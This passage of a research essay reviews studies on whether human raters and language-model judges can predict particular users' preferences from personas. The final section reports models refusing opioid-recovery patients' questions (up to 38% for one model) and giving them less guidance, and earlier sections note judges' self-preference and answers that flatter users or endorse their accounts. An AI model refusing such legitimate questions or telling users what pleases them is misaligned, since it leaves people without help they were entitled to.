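For the shop assistant whose spreadsheet removes the zeros from part numbers, a developer could give raters the supplier's file, a time limit and one of the answers, and have them rate the answer after trying to follow it. If the zeros disappeared again, raters wouldn't have to imagine how annoying that is.

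None of these experiments tested an instruction like this for rating answers, so it's only a suggestion. It would also help less where the user differs from the rater in ways that a task can't reproduce. For example, a rater who has used spreadsheets for years will still know how they work when given a beginner's file.

### Predicting what offends other people

Another way to test role-played ratings is to recruit raters from several groups and have each group predict the others' answers. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) did this with 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 600 contained the word "abortion", 600 contained "gun" and the other 1,110 were a general sample.

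About 20 US crowd workers, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents, rated each comment. They rated how offensive they found it and how offensive they thought members of the other two groups would find it, a prediction called vicarious offence. For instance, Republicans were offended by a comment that Trump and everyone associated with "the insurrection" should be in prison, and they wrongly expected Independents to be offended too.

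The researchers compared each group's majority verdict with what the majority of another group had predicted. They also compared the groups' own verdicts with each other. This provides a useful baseline, because it shows how well people would have predicted another group by simply giving their own opinion. The figures are Cohen's kappas:

| Who predicts whom | General: own opinion | General: prediction | Abortion: own opinion | Abortion: prediction |
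|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats predict Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Independents predict Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Republicans predict Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Independents predict Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Republicans predict Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Democrats predict Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

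Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the worst predictors and the group that others understood least. That is true of the general comments, but the gaps are small. On abortion, however, Republicans predicted Independents better than Democrats did.

For persona ratings, the more important comparison is between people's predictions of another group's answers and their own opinions. On general comments, the predictions matched the other group's answers slightly better than people's own opinions did, with an average kappa less than 0.01 higher. On comments about abortion, the predictions did worse in all six cases. Republicans and Independents, for example, agreed with each other to some extent about these comments, but each group apparently expected the other to differ from them more than it did.

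I am cautious about the exact figures for abortion. On the comments about guns, agreement between groups was close to zero for both opinions and predictions, low enough that I suspect careless or very lopsided labelling. The median worker finished a batch of 30 comments in 23 minutes, answering several questions about each. Similar labelling problems may have lowered the abortion figures.

The study also measured how much the predictors agreed with one another, which researchers call rater cohesion. On general comments, Democrats and Independents agreed with each other about what would offend Republicans (kappa 0.49) more than either group agreed with Republicans. On abortion, Republicans and Independents agreed with each other about what would offend Democrats (kappa 0.57), while neither group's predictions matched Democrats' own ratings better than chance.

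A developer who hired only Republicans and Independents for this job would have seen fairly consistent labels and might have trusted them. The 94% agreement between annotators in the coding study also shows only that they were consistent with each other.

### From faces and politics to assistant answers

None of these psychology experiments involved an assistant's answers. Reading an emotion from a photograph has little in common with choosing between two explanations of a tax form. The experiments with couples are more relevant, because participants predicted the preferences of someone they knew well. If imagining the perspective of a long-term partner doesn't improve predictions, it seems unlikely to help much with a stranger described in half a page.

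One reason for doubt is that people may already consider their partner's perspective without being told to, so the instruction would add little. An annotator working through hundreds of prompts, by contrast, might not think about the user without a reminder. But the instruction also didn't help participants who had only just met, and they had less reason to be in the habit of considering each other's perspective.

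The control groups in these experiments knew whose answers they were predicting and had the same information about that person as the perspective takers. The results therefore cast doubt on getting into character, not on describing the user to raters. Unless a developer has evidence that getting into character helps, it makes more sense to give raters the relevant facts and ask them to predict the user's choice in whatever way they think best.

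The political study tests what happens when raters switch from their own opinion to a prediction, but the "persona" was only a party label, so the study is most relevant to personas that consist of a demographic group. Hostility between parties may also have distorted the predictions, whereas few raters are hostile to beginners. Raters would usually match users more closely than these figures suggest, with or without a persona, because nearly everyone rejects a plainly worse answer.

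Dong and colleagues' comparison of crowd workers with GPT-4 on the same personas is a more direct test.

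## How language-model judges rate when given a user description

Dong and colleagues gave their crowd workers the same prompts as the language models they were testing. To rate an assistant's answers, a judge received an instruction, a persona, the user's question and two answers. Here is a shortened paraphrase of the prompt, with an invented persona and question:

> Below are a user's profile, a question from that user, and answers from assistants A and B. Choose the answer that this user would most likely prefer. Also rate your certainty from 1 to 100. Give a low number if the profile contains hardly any evidence of the user's preference, and a high number if the evidence is direct and explicit.
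>
> Profile: woman, 34, born and living in Kenya, university degree, full-time job, married, Christian.
>
> Question: Should schools ban mobile phones?
>
> (The two answers follow.)

The judge replies with a letter and a number. Researchers then check whether the letter matches the answer that the real user preferred.

### Choices in designing the prompt

Researchers can also have the judge score each answer and use the higher score to decide the label, or they can obtain a probability for each option. A language model computes how likely every possible next word is before it writes one, so researchers can look up the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B". Splits of 0.95 to 0.05 and 0.55 to 0.45 both produce the label A, but in the second, A is only slightly more likely than B.

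Another option is to ask the model to state percentages. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) includes both kinds of prompt for survey questions. To get percentages, the researchers ask the model what share of people with a given attribute would choose each answer. To get probabilities, they tell the model to imagine having that attribute and pick one answer. Only the second prompt asks the model to answer as if it had the attribute, so the results could differ because of the wording as well as the type of output.

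*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes three ways to introduce a persona. Researchers can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or have the model continue an interview as a person who has already stated their gender.

Some evidence favours the third person. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared giving the model a persona from a country with asking it to forecast how a respondent from that country would answer. The forecasts aligned better in all 13 combinations of language and country for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 11 for Qwen, and in only 7 for Claude. With GPT-5.4, the gains for Britain, Canada and the United States were very small. These results are about countries, so they may not carry over to individual users.

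Users sometimes have no preference, so researchers have to decide whether the judge may declare a tie. Dong and colleagues found that models rarely declared one when allowed to. They recommend asking the judge how certain it is instead, because researchers can then choose how many low-certainty labels to discard. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), the judge sees examples of the person's past ratings. It first decides whether the person has a preference, and picks the preferred response only if they do.

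The order of the answers also affects the judge's choice. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o ranked four conversations, each with a different assistant, presented in random order. It ranked the first one best 33.8% of the time and the last one best 15.0% of the time, although each position should have won about 25% of the time. The real users' choices were much more even. Shuffling the answers, as Dong and colleagues did, prevents this bias from favouring one assistant overall, but it doesn't correct the individual labels. When a user's preferred answer happens to come last, the judge is still more likely to choose the wrong one.

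### An early test against real users

Dong and colleagues tested four models in 2024: GPT-4 (the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to their appendix), GPT-3.5, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. They used four datasets in which the correct answer came from the person the persona described. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

| Dataset | What the judge had to identify | GPT-4 | Command R+ | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
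|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The assistant's answer that the user scored higher | 72.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| OpinionQA | The person's answer to a survey question | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| Empathic Conversations | The reaction to a news article that the person wrote | 59.1% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 52.9% |
| Personal Reddit | The response that the person wrote | 94.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 79.6% |

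Only PRISM contains ratings of an assistant's answers. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, wrote their own prompts and scored answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The personas in this test consisted of age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment, education, marital status and religion. Dong and colleagues used the first 1,000 items and counted two answers as tied if their scores out of 100 differed by 10 points or less. They removed refusals and any answers written by the judge's own model, since a judge may favour its own answers.

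Dong and colleagues took one two-option question from each of 15 topics in OpinionQA, which draws on Pew Research Center surveys, and used 200 people's answers to each question. A benchmark of 50% is probably too low here, because a judge could do better by always predicting the more common answer. They don't report how well this strategy would have done.

### Stated certainty

Dong and colleagues had the models rate their certainty to address persona sparsity, the problem of personas that contain too little information. If the ratings identify these cases, developers can discard the affected labels and keep the rest. The study used 80 as the threshold for high certainty.

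This seemed to work with GPT-4. On PRISM, it was right on 90% of the 120 items where its certainty was high and 70% of the other 871. (The paper gives the first figure as 90.8%, but it was right on 108 of the 120, which is 90.0%.) On the survey questions, it was right 80% of the time when certain and 60% otherwise.

The threshold didn't transfer to other models. Llama 3 gave high certainty ratings on about three quarters of the PRISM items, while Command R+ gave them on only 2 of about 3,000 survey answers. GPT-3.5 was slightly less accurate on survey questions when its certainty was high. Developers would therefore need some real users' ratings to set a threshold for each judge. Even with GPT-4, they would have to discard about seven of every eight PRISM labels.

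### Crowd workers on the same task

To compare GPT-4 with people, Dong and colleagues recruited 30 Americans, balanced by gender and political affiliation. For each of 30 items, a participant read a persona, predicted that person's answer to a survey question and rated their own certainty in the prediction. Three participants judged each of the 300 items.

| | GPT-4 | Majority of three crowd workers |
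|---|---|---|
| All 300 items | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Items with high certainty | 79.2% (38 of 48) | 71.4% (30 of 42) |

The overall difference is three items. Individual crowd workers were right 59.6% of the time, so some of the human score comes from combining three opinions. Dong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 surpassed people on high-certainty items, but with so few items that gap could be due to chance. GPT-4 and the crowd workers were also not necessarily certain about the same items.

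This experiment is often relevant to people who want to replace human raters, but it used only opinion questions, and the persona's attributes probably matter more for political views than for preferences between an assistant's answers. The experiment also had no group of crowd workers without personas. It is evidence that GPT-4 and strangers guessed survey answers from a short profile about equally well, and that neither did very well.

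### How much the persona added

Dong and colleagues also shortened the personas, first to education, location and ethnicity, and then to religion alone, which they considered less important. Adding up the counts in their tables gives these results for GPT-4 on PRISM:

| Persona | High certainty | Lower certainty | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 108 of 120 | 612 of 871 | 720 of 991 (72.7%) |
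| Education, location, ethnicity | 104 of 115 | 594 of 873 | 698 of 988 (70.6%) |
| Religion only | 81 of 92 | 642 of 903 | 723 of 995 (72.7%) |

GPT-4 did as well when given only the user's religion as when given the full persona. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the many pairs in PRISM where one answer is plainly better.

This also changes what the certainty ratings mean. The prompt reserved the highest ratings for cases where the profile contains direct and explicit evidence, yet GPT-4 gave high certainty ratings to 92 items when the profile listed only religion, and it was right on 88% of them. Religion can hardly have decided so many questions, so the ratings were presumably high because one answer was plainly better. If so, a developer who kept only the high-certainty labels would mostly keep pairs that can be judged without a persona.

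On the survey questions, by contrast, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 63.4% with all attributes to 61.2% with three and 58.8% with religion alone, and the number of high-certainty items fell from 480 to 239 to 10. Opinion questions have no better or worse answers, so GPT-4 had to rely on the persona, and its certainty reflected how much information the persona contained.

The evidence on PRISM is somewhat mixed. By the same calculation, Command R+ scored 71.9% with all attributes and 67.1% with religion alone. Dong and colleagues' appendix also reports accuracy on PRISM as 72.8% with a persona and 68.5% without one. The caption attributes both numbers to Command R+, but the first is GPT-4's score in the main results, so the two may come from different models. If they come from the same model, the persona added about four points to a score that was already about 18 points above chance.

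### Comparing with an unconditioned judge

A judge could reach a similar score without a persona. Suppose one answer is plainly better in 40% of pairs, and any competent judge picks the user's choice in 95% of those. In the other 60%, the judge can only guess. Its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 68%. Someone who compared this with the 50% expected from chance might attribute the 18-point difference to the persona, even though the judge didn't need one to reach 68%.

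It is even more informative to look at which labels change. Let f be the share of verdicts that change when the judge sees the persona, and p the share of those changes that end up matching the user's choice. As there are only two options, every changed verdict either becomes right or becomes wrong, so the gain in accuracy is

f × (2p − 1)

If adding a persona changes 20 of 100 verdicts, making 11 right and 9 wrong, accuracy rises by only two points. The labels would look tailored to different users, but nearly half of the changes would be mistakes. Verdicts can also change by chance, because researchers often let models vary their output, as Dong and colleagues did. Running the judge twice without a persona would show how many verdicts change by chance.

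### Pairs on which judges disagree

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a test with fewer easy pairs. From PRISM, they kept users with at least five preference pairs, questions that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five model judges strongly disagreed. This left 16,705 pairs from 723 users. They then tried Dong and colleagues' prompt with the users' demographics:

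| Judge | No description | Demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 53.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Only the smallest model scored clearly higher with the demographics, and that score was slightly above the largest model's score without them.

Judges given no persona score close to 50% here partly because Ryan and colleagues chose pairs on which five judges disagreed. Another judge without information about the user is likely to do little better than guess on such pairs. These scores therefore understate how often judges are right on ordinary pairs, but they make it easier to see what a persona adds. Disagreement among models doesn't prove that users would disagree. Some of these pairs may contain two nearly equal answers, which the same user might rate differently on another day.

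Demographics explain little of the variance in people's judgments, which is consistent with their small effect on language-model judges. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) adds that demographic information could move a judge's predictions either towards a group's real judgments or away from them, which would also keep the average gain small.

### Demographics, stated preferences and inferred personas

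Other descriptions contain more direct evidence of what a user likes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, tested several with OpenAI's o3 on a 15% sample of PRISM, averaging five runs:

| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Self-description | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| User's weights for qualities such as factuality and creativity | 63.6% |
| Persona that o3 inferred | 64.0% |
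| User's stated requirements for how an AI should behave | 64.2% |
| Inferred persona, requirements and weights together | 66.2% |

Each description helped a little, and combining three added almost four points. The table has no margins of error, so the ranking of the single descriptions may not mean much.

People's own statements about what they want from an AI added less than two points, and the examples in *P-GenRM* suggest why. One user values "honesty and integrity above all", and another wants the AI to be kind, respectful and truthful. Hardly anyone would object to these preferences, so they don't help a judge choose between two polite, accurate answers. A stated preference that nearly everybody shares can be as uninformative as a demographic profile.

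*P-GenRM* likewise found that, on Ryan and colleagues' harder pairs, demographics added less than half a percentage point to the accuracy of two Llama models that reasoned before choosing. But a more elaborate method raised o3's accuracy from 56.3% to 63.9%. The judge used the user's past choices and stated criteria to write a persona for the question at hand, turned that persona into a list of weighted criteria, and scored both answers against the list.

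That gain is larger than any in the table, but the judge also had evidence of the user's earlier choices, so the description doesn't account for all of it. Having a persona can't account for all of it either, because inferred personas have had mixed results elsewhere. When Ryan and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B only a persona that the model had written from a user's earlier choices, it scored 53.8%, slightly below its score without one.

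In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had five models summarise users' earlier choices as personas and gave the summaries to two judges. On PRISM, the judges' accuracy rose from about 56% to between 57% and 58%. On conversations from Arena, the public comparison site, accuracy fell for nine of the ten combinations of summarising model and judge, though the margins of error there are about four points. Their own method, which trains a model to describe what the user would want from the current question, reached 59% on PRISM.

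The better results in these studies mostly come from methods that work out what matters to the user for a particular question. But the methods also use different judges and different amounts of the user's history, so it isn't possible to tell how much each of these differences contributes.

### From a profile to the user's criteria

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, separated working out a user's criteria from applying them, two steps that the other tests combine. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of about five things that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the list and another to avoid it. The judge is correct if it prefers the first answer.

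Without any information about the user, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash itself, scored between 72% and 76% in the three subject areas. GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 71%. When shown the user's actual list, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 98% and 99%.

The profiles in this study contained up to ten of the user's earlier questions and the background the user had provided with them, rather than demographics. Adding these profiles to the prompt lowered the judges' accuracy. Ma and colleagues explain that most of these judges had learned to score answers from the question alone, without a profile. After judges were fine-tuned on data with profiles, profiles improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with one Llama model, but in only 5 of 15 with a smaller one. Training a separate model to turn the profile into a list of likely criteria worked more consistently. With these lists, judges recovered the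 lost accuracy and were often more accurate than they had been without a profile.

A strong model can evidently apply a list of criteria easily, as GPT-4 did on the Reddit posts that openly matched a profile. The hard part is inferring what someone wants from a particular answer based on facts about them.

However, the scores don't measure agreement with users, because no user chose between these answers. Ma and colleagues assume that each user would prefer the answer that covers their list, but a real user might find that answer too long or dislike its tone.

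The two answers also differ in helpfulness, not just personal fit, which could help a judge pick the right one without knowing the user. Human annotators scored both highly for general quality, but the rejected answers averaged 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others. Another reason, which Ma and colleagues mention, is that personal criteria often overlap with ordinary good advice. For example, one user's list included communicating with a supervisor, which a sensible answer to a problem at work might recommend to anybody.

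### Individual users and averages

In 2025, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back to talk to four assistants and rank the conversations. GPT-4o then read each person's demographics, values and stated preferences for AI behaviour, and ranked the same four conversations as if it were that person. *PRISM-X* compares the model's rankings with the participants' own in 1,855 cases.

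GPT-4o identified the user's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.22 with the users' own, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The two shares add up to 1, so GPT-4o ordered (1 + 0.22) / 2 = 61% of pairs as the user did. That is lower than the 73% in Dong and colleagues' test, although the personas contained more information. In the newer study, three or all four of the assistants in each comparison used versions of the same small Llama model, so they were more alike and there were probably fewer obvious choices.

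People weren't perfectly consistent either. They both ranked and scored the conversations, and their top-scored conversation was also their top-ranked one 68.8% of the time. The tau between their scores and ranks was 0.57, which means the two agreed on the order of about 79% of pairs, ignoring tied scores. Because people gave the scores and ranks in the same session, these figures probably overstate how well anyone could predict their ratings on another day, but GPT-4o was still well below them. A judge given no persona might also do better than the 25% expected from guessing, so 25% is too low a baseline for measuring the persona's contribution.

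GPT-4o was much better at predicting averages. Its estimates of the four assistants' popularity across all participants correlated at 0.99 with the real figures. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, and GPT-4o may not have needed the personas to predict it. For instance, both people and simulated users tended to rank longer conversations higher, so a judge whose ratings follow people's general preferences could get the averages right without using the personas.

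With only four assistants, a high correlation can also hide a mistake about two that are close together. GPT-4o swapped the top two, ranking an assistant trained on everyone's preferences above one that was also adapted to the individual. Participants favoured the individually adapted assistant by a margin small enough to be due to chance, so the swap may not mean much. But anyone using personas to find out whether personalisation is worthwhile would need the judge to get this comparison right.

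## Rating as a novice or an expert

A rater and the user described in a persona understand an answer in roughly the same way if they differ only in taste or circumstances, but a difference in expertise changes what each of them notices in it. A rater playing a novice has to ignore things they know, while one playing an expert has to notice things they don't know about, which a description of the expert can't teach them.

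Suppose a user is thinking of buying a fund that gained 50% in one year and lost 40% in the next, and asks how much it returned per year on average. The assistant replies that the fund's annualised return was 5%, because 50 − 40 = 10 and half of 10 is 5.

This answer doesn't explain "annualised", and it is wrong. An investment of $100 would have grown to $150, then shrunk to $90. The annualised return is the constant yearly rate that produces the same result, which is √0.9 − 1, or about −5%. Now imagine a rater who has read a little about investing, enough to know the word but not enough to spot the mistake:

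| Reader | The word "annualised" | The calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Actual beginner | Possibly a mystery | Looks right |
| Rater playing a beginner | Familiar, so easy to overlook | Looks right |
| Rater playing a fund manager | Familiar | Looks right |
| Actual fund manager | Familiar | Wrong, since the fund lost money |

The rater will probably score the answer too highly in both roles. A more detailed persona would help only if its author already knew what was wrong with the answer, and so thought to write that the beginner has never seen the word "annualised" or that the fund manager knows yearly returns compound.

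Hiring a specialist makes the expert rating reliable but the novice rating harder, because the specialist immediately sees mistakes that a novice would miss. If the instruction is to predict the novice's rating, the specialist should ignore those mistakes, but if it is to judge how well the response serves the novice, they should penalise them heavily.

### The curse of knowledge

People who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, measured how this bias develops as people learn. They had 131 students go through a list of 40 trivia questions three times. After answering each question, the students saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. A separate group of 100 students had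 answered 44% of the questions correctly on average.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the students answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Their average estimate for other students | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Correlation between estimated and actual difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

For rating answers, the fall in the correlation matters more than the growing overestimate. A rater who overestimates beginners by the same amount every time can still tell which of two explanations is easier, but one who confuses easy material with hard material will sometimes get this wrong.

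In the first round, students could use their own experience as evidence. If they didn't know an answer or took a long time to find it, other people probably found it hard too. By the third round they knew nearly all the answers, so their own performance was much weaker evidence. Tullis and Feder found that the students did rely on it less, but had nothing better to replace it with. This could explain why, in earlier studies that Tullis and Feder cite, neither warnings about the bias nor rewards for avoiding it made a difference.

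Knowledge also has advantages. In a second experiment, students saw the answers to only half of the questions, and they judged the relative difficulty of those questions more accurately than that of the rest, presumably because an obscure answer is a sign of a hard question. Similarly, someone who knows what "annualised" means may be able to recognise it as jargon if they stop to think about it.

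These effects are fairly small, and learning a few trivia answers doesn't make anyone an expert. In a 1999 study, which the training company OpenSesame summarises on its blog, Pamela Hinds tested people with real differences in experience. Participants predicted how long beginners would need for a task on a phone, and those with more expertise underestimated the time more. Hinds asked experts to remember how they had learned the skill, then gave them a list of problems that beginners commonly have, but neither improved their predictions. The list closely resembles a detailed novice persona, so its failure is discouraging for persona ratings, although other remedies might still work.

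People may also not realise that information is making their predictions worse. Participants in three experiments earned money by predicting how uninformed people would perform, and in some situations they valued information that reduced their earnings (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006, *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*). Raters might likewise ask for a model answer to check against, without realising that it could make them worse at judging what a beginner would understand.

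*Expert judgements versus reader feedback* is the study most similar to rating an assistant's answers. Fifteen technical writers marked the places in a public information brochure that they thought would cause readers problems. Thirty readers from the target audience then evaluated the same brochure. The two sets of problems overlapped little, and the writers predicted only a small proportion of the problems readers reported, even though their profession was explaining things to the public.

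### Whether a model can play someone who knows less

A language model's training data contain many explanations of annualised returns, so a model judge playing a beginner has the same difficulty as a specialist playing one. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models cannot "unknow" what they have learned. It recommends specifying the concepts, strategies and resources available to a simulated learner, and the misconceptions that cause the learner's mistakes. For the fund question, "a novice investor" might become "someone who knows what a percentage is, has never seen the word 'annualised' and thinks yearly returns simply add up".

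Models make mistakes even with such a profile. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils that teachers use to practise teaching. Each pupil had a profile of what it knew and what it got wrong. For instance, a pupil might always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, and so think that 52 − 17 is 45. They looked for competence leakage, where a simulated pupil shows more ability than its profile allows.

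The researchers examined 130 conversations containing 3,339 utterances by simulated pupils. The most common problem was that pupils knew too much or solved problems too well, which accounted for 37% of violations in a lesson on addition, 67% in one on subtraction and 55% in one on science. In another 8% to 12% of violations, the pupil showed too much insight into its own thinking, for example by recognising its misconception. The researchers selected only conversations with at least one violation, so these percentages don't show how often simulated pupils fail.

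Xu and colleagues then took moments when a pupil had been too competent and tested whether the same thing would happen again. GPT-5.3-chat broke the subtraction profile in 62% of tests when given only the teacher's question, and in 90% when its instructions included the preceding conversation. For the science lesson, the figures were 22% and 47%. More capable models generally kept to the profiles better, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. Compared with no reasoning, high reasoning effort made GPT-5.5 slightly better on isolated questions but worse when it had the conversation.

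Some researchers are trying to change the model instead of its instructions. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explores removing knowledge from a model through further training, to create a simulated novice for human students to teach. If the novice is too competent, the students may stop explaining and checking, and accept its answers instead.

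*HACHIMI-II* (2026) simulates students using a separate model of the learner. It updates its estimate of what the learner knows at each step and applies fixed rules to turn that estimate into constraints on the simulated student's behaviour. In three datasets, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions of accuracy among simulated and real students was 2.4 to 8.4 times smaller than with the best competing method. This distance is roughly how far the simulated students' scores would have to move on average to match the real ones.

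A model judge only has to predict which answer a beginner would choose, which is easier in one respect than making a beginner's mistakes. Competence leakage therefore casts more doubt on telling the judge to rate as if it were a beginner than on asking it to predict a beginner's choice. But to predict well, the judge still needs to know which parts of an answer beginners find difficult.

The evidence on that isn't encouraging. *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease* (2025) compared readability scores with people's eye movements, which reflect how hard they find the text at each moment. It used original texts and manually simplified versions to separate the effect of style from that of content. Both language models and traditional formulas predicted reading ease poorly. But people can read a text easily without understanding it. A beginner could read the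 fund answer without a pause and come away believing that the fund had made money.

### Four programmers and their preferred models

The coding study *From Feelings to Metrics* had model judges rate answers for four personas with increasing experience: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. The judges compared answers from pairs of models to programming problems from two benchmarks. The prompts were the original problems, versions that a model had rewritten for each persona, or neutral rewordings as a control. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won on one of the benchmarks:

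| Opponent | Prompts | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Personalised | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | Personalised | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

On the original prompts, changing the persona from beginner to advanced developer reversed the result. The study has 16 combinations of persona and model pair, including two pairs not in the table. Personalising the prompts turned a statistically significant majority for one model into a significant majority for the other in five of these combinations, while neutral rewording did so in none.

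These reversals had little to do with correctness. On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B each solved the problem about 94% of the time. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like answers. The beginner persona calls for explanation and the advanced one for brevity, so the judges could choose mostly by length, without working out what a beginner would fail to understand.

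Each persona's weights for qualities such as clarity also made little difference. With equal weights, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B 4% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the developer. The reversal must therefore come mainly from the judges' verdicts on each quality, which differed because the judges knew who the answer was for.

A 3% win rate for GPT-5.1 would mean that beginners almost unanimously prefer GPT-OSS-20B. Real beginners vary, and some just want code they can paste, but every comparison for beginners used the same persona. The preference for GPT-OSS-20B also seems to depend on how the prompt is written, since the judges preferred GPT-5.1's answers when personalised prompts reflected what the beginner wanted.

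The three model judges gave the same verdict 78% of the time on average. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters, was 0.39. These figures imply chance agreement of about (0.78 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 64%, which is high because one model often won most of the comparisons. Agreement was lowest, at 64%, when the judges compared two Qwen models of different sizes, which was the closest contest.

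Two of the judges, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, were also the models being compared. Excluding their judgments lowered GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B on the advanced developer's personalised prompts from 58% to 40%, so in a close comparison the choice of judge can affect the result as much as the choice of persona.

### What a novice likes and what helps

A beginner might be very happy with the answer about the fund because it's short, its arithmetic is easy to follow, and it makes the fund look profitable. A rater who predicted the beginner's rating perfectly would then give a high score, and training an assistant on that score would reward the answer's mistake.

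Emotional support is a less obvious example. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two model judges then scored the responses for soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of what happened or who is to blame).

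The researchers also showed 94 US adults one post each, with the three responses in random order, and asked how helpful each response was. The table gives behaviour scores as differences from the response without a role, in standard deviations. The helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 4 and cover 30 of the posts.

| | No role | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0 | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | 0 | −0.08 | +0.22 |
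| Endorsing | 0 | +0.21 | −0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 2.73 | 2.87 | 2.78 |

The friend and the therapist both offered more comfort, but the friend agreed more with the person's version of events, while the therapist questioned it more. The lay raters found the two about equally helpful. Chi and colleagues worry that agreeing too readily could reinforce a distressing interpretation, such as the belief that a friend cancelled dinner out of spite.

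I would not conclude much from the equal ratings, because the differences in behaviour were modest. The study also didn't measure whether anyone felt better or worse afterwards. Agreeing with someone who has been treated badly may be the right thing to do. The raters were standing in for the people in distress who wrote the posts, and those people might have had a clearer preference.

Stronger evidence comes from asking the lay raters to identify the behaviours themselves. Even with a simplified scoring guide, their majority vote caught only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsing that two clinically trained raters had both marked. This suggests that people given an expert's criteria still miss some of what the expert sees. Merely telling raters "you are a therapist" would presumably help even less.

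The model judges' scores agreed more closely with the average of the two trained raters' scores (weighted kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 across the three behaviours) than the average lay rating did (0.41 to 0.53). But this comparison covers only about 60 responses, and the trained raters' agreement with each other on endorsing had a kappa of just 0.40. Models may still be better substitutes for experts than for novices, at least when they have detailed criteria, since rating as an expert doesn't require them to simulate a lack of knowledge.

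### Patients, caregivers and practitioners

In medicine, the same question can come from people with different knowledge and needs. Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking*, took 5,107 questions from a Reddit community for people recovering from opioid addiction and had a model rewrite each one as a patient, a caregiver and a practitioner might ask it. Wording and personal details, such as a parent's description of a son in withdrawal, revealed the asker's role. Five models then answered the rewritten questions.

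The researchers used classifiers to score how much guidance and emotional support each answer contained, and a standard formula to score its readability. The table shows average changes compared with the question without a role, and how often the models refused to answer:

| Asker | Guidance | Support | Readability | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | – | – | – | 8% |
| Patient | −15% | +15% | +27% to +43%, depending on the model | 15% |
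| Caregiver | −23% | +19% | +24% | 9% |
| Practitioner | No significant change | −9% | −15% | 5% |

Patients and caregivers received warmer, simpler answers that contained less guidance. Patients were also the most likely to receive no answer, and one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 38% of their questions. Kaur and colleagues worry that the people who most need information get less of it.

The refusals are clearly a problem for a patient seeking help. Whether less guidance is also a problem depends on what the person can use. Someone on the third day of withdrawal may prefer two clear steps and some encouragement, while a mother arranging her son's treatment may need every detail. The study measured the amount of guidance rather than its accuracy, and no patients, caregivers or practitioners rated the answers, so it can't show which versions they would prefer.

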